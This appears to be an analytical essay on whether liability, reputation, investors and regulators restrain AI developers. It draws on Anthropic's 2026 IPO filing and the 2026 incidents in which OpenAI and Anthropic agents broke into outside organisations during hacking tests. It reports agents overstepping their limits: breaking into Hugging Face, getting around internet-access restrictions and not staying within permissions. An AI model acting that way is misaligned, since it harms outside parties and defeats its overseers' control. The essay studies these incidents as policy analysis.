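A company that sells shares to the public must describe what could reduce their value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes these risks in 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX described its own in 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

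Anthropic told investors that customers and users might sue over harm caused by its agents, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It said courts have not settled whether an agent's work is a product, a service or something else, or when an agent's actions legally bind the business that uses it. Anthropic's contracts limit how much it can owe, but it warned that these limits might be unenforceable or inadequate.

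Contractual limits on liability can bind only the people who agreed to them, so a stranger harmed by an agent could still sue for the full amount.

Anthropic also expects that it could lose customers after an accident. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that the company warns of lost revenue and brand damage if it misjudges when a model is ready for release. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic wins business customers partly by emphasising safety and depends on a few large ones, including Microsoft and SpaceX. Its executives could therefore fear losing one large customer more than losing thousands of small ones.

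Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that an accident at another developer could harm it by damaging the whole industry's reputation. On insurance, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning that perhaps not even the entire industry could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

These warnings show that Anthropic's managers and lawyers have thought about the checks the sceptic describes. But the warnings are weak evidence that the checks change what the company does. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, so it has a strong reason to list every danger it can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

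OpenAI also warned investors about risks when it raised money in March 2026. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports that these included OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, possible chip shortages, and lawsuits, some over suicides. A spokesperson called the warnings standard legal language that had been in place for years.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. This omission is partly because an IPO filing covers shareholders' losses, which would be the same in a $10 trillion disaster as in a $2 trillion one.

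### Who could make Anthropic slow down?

Cautious managers protect strangers only if shareholders let them, and other shareholders have unusually little power over Anthropic's founders. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so nobody can buy the company against their wishes. They generally have to wait up to a year after the listing before selling their shares. Until then, they resemble the undiversified executive in the running example, except that they can't easily lose their jobs for being too careful.

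A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. If they care about strangers, their caution can keep growing with the size of a possible disaster, whereas an executive worried about her shares can lose no more than they are worth.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh shareholders' profits against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives them a legal reason to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't set how much lower.

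It is unclear how much difference these arrangements make. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust is good for general governance but was not designed for AI safety. The founders' freedom also lets them take more risk if they think the company needs to.

### The break-ins of 2026

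In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Free Press Journal mentions another case in which OpenAI's agents breached an Australian health data portal.

Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly set-up tests, some as early as April. Both companies were running their own agents in these tests, so neither could blame a client for giving the agents too much freedom.

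These accidents should have been relatively easy for the sceptic's checks to prevent, because the developers could afford to pay for the damage and had famous brands to protect. Their business customers also had reason to wonder whether the same agents might misbehave in the customers' own systems. Yet the accidents happened at two companies within a few months.

An accident doesn't prove that a company was careless, because even the right amount of care leaves some risk. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in, there is a 63% chance of at least one break-in. But OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after the victim had announced it, which suggests poor monitoring as well as bad luck. A company that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't act to protect its reputation until it is too late.

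### What the developers stopped doing

Both developers then gave up things they wanted to do. The table lists the main steps they took in 2026 and what led to each.

| Date | Step | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks | Its models' break-ins |
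| 1 September | OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers | OpenAI's own tests of the model |
| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions |

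The August pauses came after outsiders had suffered harm, much as nuclear utilities began inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island. The pauses show that a developer reacts to an accident that embarrasses it, but not that it would have taken the same precautions without one.

The restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 are better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before releasing what worried it. GPT-6.1 might have earned money within weeks. But OpenAI took both steps after the summer's break-ins, so we can't tell whether it would have been as careful a year earlier. Restricting Astra also cost OpenAI less than withholding it would have, since the company soon began selling a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

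Fear of damages alone probably can't explain the pauses, because the damages for breaking into one company would be small compared with what a delay would cost a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Other possible reasons are concern for reputation, fear of regulators, managers' own alarm and worry that the next accident would be much worse. An agent that escapes its limits can also damage the developer's own systems, which is a good reason to stop work even if nobody outside finds out.

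A pause is also easier for a large company to justify. Suppose a two-week delay cost OpenAI $200 million. Its owners have $1.25 trillion at stake, so they would gain if the pause lowered the chance of ruin by more than 0.016 percentage points. For a $2 billion company facing the same cost, the reduction would have to exceed 10 percentage points. OpenAI's seemingly unusual caution may therefore be roughly what we should expect from a company of its size.

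### Why they kept racing

Other decisions suggest less restraint. In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some of its training after the break-ins. But it had given itself an exception for when a rival is close behind, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company.

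Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to slow down. In an essay published on 12 September and quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, he also promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe.

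thezvi reads the share-offering document as less ambitious. Anthropic committed itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but in his account it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to build AI systems that help to develop their successors.

Anthropic is like the executive in the running example, who would not buy a safeguard alone but had good reason to support a rule for every company. Amodei may sincerely believe that going slower would be safer and that stopping alone would achieve little, because less careful companies would take the lead. In that case, his caution benefits strangers only if his competitors agree to slow down too or a government requires it.

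Both companies also kept releasing powerful models. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The releases show that neither developer thought the summer's accidents were a reason to stop competing, though a careful company might well have released the models too, after enough testing.

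### Did the break-in cost OpenAI its reputation?

OpenAI's business kept growing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in the first month of the third quarter. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, relaying CNBC, reports that revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion. OpenAI's value rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics. Both accounts of the November funding round rely on unnamed sources.

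This makes it unlikely that customers left in large numbers, but the attack may still have hurt OpenAI's reputation. Measuring the loss would require knowing what OpenAI would have been worth without the attack, which nobody can observe. If it would have been worth $1.3 trillion, the attack cost its owners $50 billion even though their shares rose.

A loss of ordinary size would be almost impossible to detect in OpenAI's valuation. If OpenAI lost the same 2.31% as the British companies that harmed their own customers or investors, the loss would be about $29 billion. Between September and November, the valuation it hoped for fell by about five times that amount, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

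Most of that fall probably had other causes. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes investors' doubts about OpenAI's heavy losses and about AI spending in general. OpenAI had also sought the higher figure in September, when investors already knew about the attack.

The value that investors discussed for Anthropic fell by a quarter, from $2 trillion in early October to $1.5 trillion at the listing, while OpenAI's fell by 11%. If the attack on Hugging Face had done OpenAI unusual harm, we might expect OpenAI's value to have fallen by more than Anthropic's. But the comparison is rough, because Anthropic's models had caused break-ins too and the two companies' finances are very different. In the latest quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million.

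Private funding rounds are also a poor measure of reputation. A few investors negotiate the price over several weeks, so no single day shows their reaction to the news. Anthropic's listing will make future accidents easier to study because its shares now trade daily, though ordinary price movements could still hide a substantial loss.

The evidence rules out one strong version of the sceptic's argument, in which clients desert a developer as soon as its agents attack a stranger. Many clients seem to have kept buying, perhaps because they still found the agents useful or because rival models had caused similar accidents. If every leading developer's agents have caused a break-in, switching developers doesn't help a client avoid the problem.

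### What officials did

Governments responded quickly but had placed few burdens on companies by the autumn. In late September the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers and competition, confirmed that it was investigating AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation takes up lawyers' and executives' time, but any penalty or new restrictions that followed would be a larger burden.

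The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. The Free Press Journal reports that he expected the developers or users who instruct them to be liable. He was less certain whether an innocent user would be liable if their agent did something nobody could have foreseen. His remarks make it harder for a developer to present an accident as nobody's fault, but they don't establish how much the developer would owe.

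On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and use outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors might find dangerous faults before they cause an accident. A company that ignored their findings would risk embarrassment but would not automatically lose the right to sell its models.

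Private lawsuits may be more expensive. Moran mentions one in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Suing before a catastrophe is difficult because nobody has yet suffered the loss, but a lawsuit can reveal what a company knew.

Ramakrishnan's proposals would help people who have already suffered harm. If an AI model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, he would let the victim take the case to a jury without further proof of how the developer was careless. For example, a company whose files an agent had stolen would not need to identify the missing test or safeguard. He would also extend the duty of care to cover some purely financial and emotional injuries.

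None of these official responses was as severe as Cruise's loss of its licence. OpenAI imposed its longest interruptions on itself and could decide when to end them.

### Are operators holding their agents back?

Businesses that use AI agents have their own reasons to be careful. An agent may have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). It might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Limits on liability in developers' contracts can also leave the business using the agent with much of the loss.

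Suppose a fault in a model causes an operator's agent to lose $10 million of clients' money. If the contract limits the developer's share to $1 million, the operator has to cover the other $9 million, and its insurance may exclude losses caused by AI. It also risks losing those clients. A well-informed operator would want a person to approve large payments, at least until it had seen the agent work reliably.

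But demand for agents seems to have grown despite these risks. Exame reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* its business with companies doubled in the third quarter. Anthropic claims in its filing that Claude has had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Both companies were trying to attract investors, so they had reason to choose flattering measures. Even so, fear of liability or embarrassment clearly didn't stop businesses as a group from buying more.

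Sales figures don't measure how carefully those businesses use what they buy. One company might spend a lot on agents and require approval for every payment, while another might spend very little and give a single agent control of its bank account. A business that uses no agents may be afraid of an accident, or it may have found that they don't do its work well enough.

The permissions that operators give their agents would be more useful evidence. If operators tightened these after the attack on Hugging Face, or after learning that their insurance excluded AI, that would suggest that fear of an accident affects how they work. Separating large operators from small ones would help, because the small ones have less to lose and may not have anyone whose job is to read the insurance policy. Which permissions they tightened would also matter, because an operator worried about its own clients would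 first restrict what an agent can do to their files and money, and might leave the agent's access to the rest of the internet unchanged.
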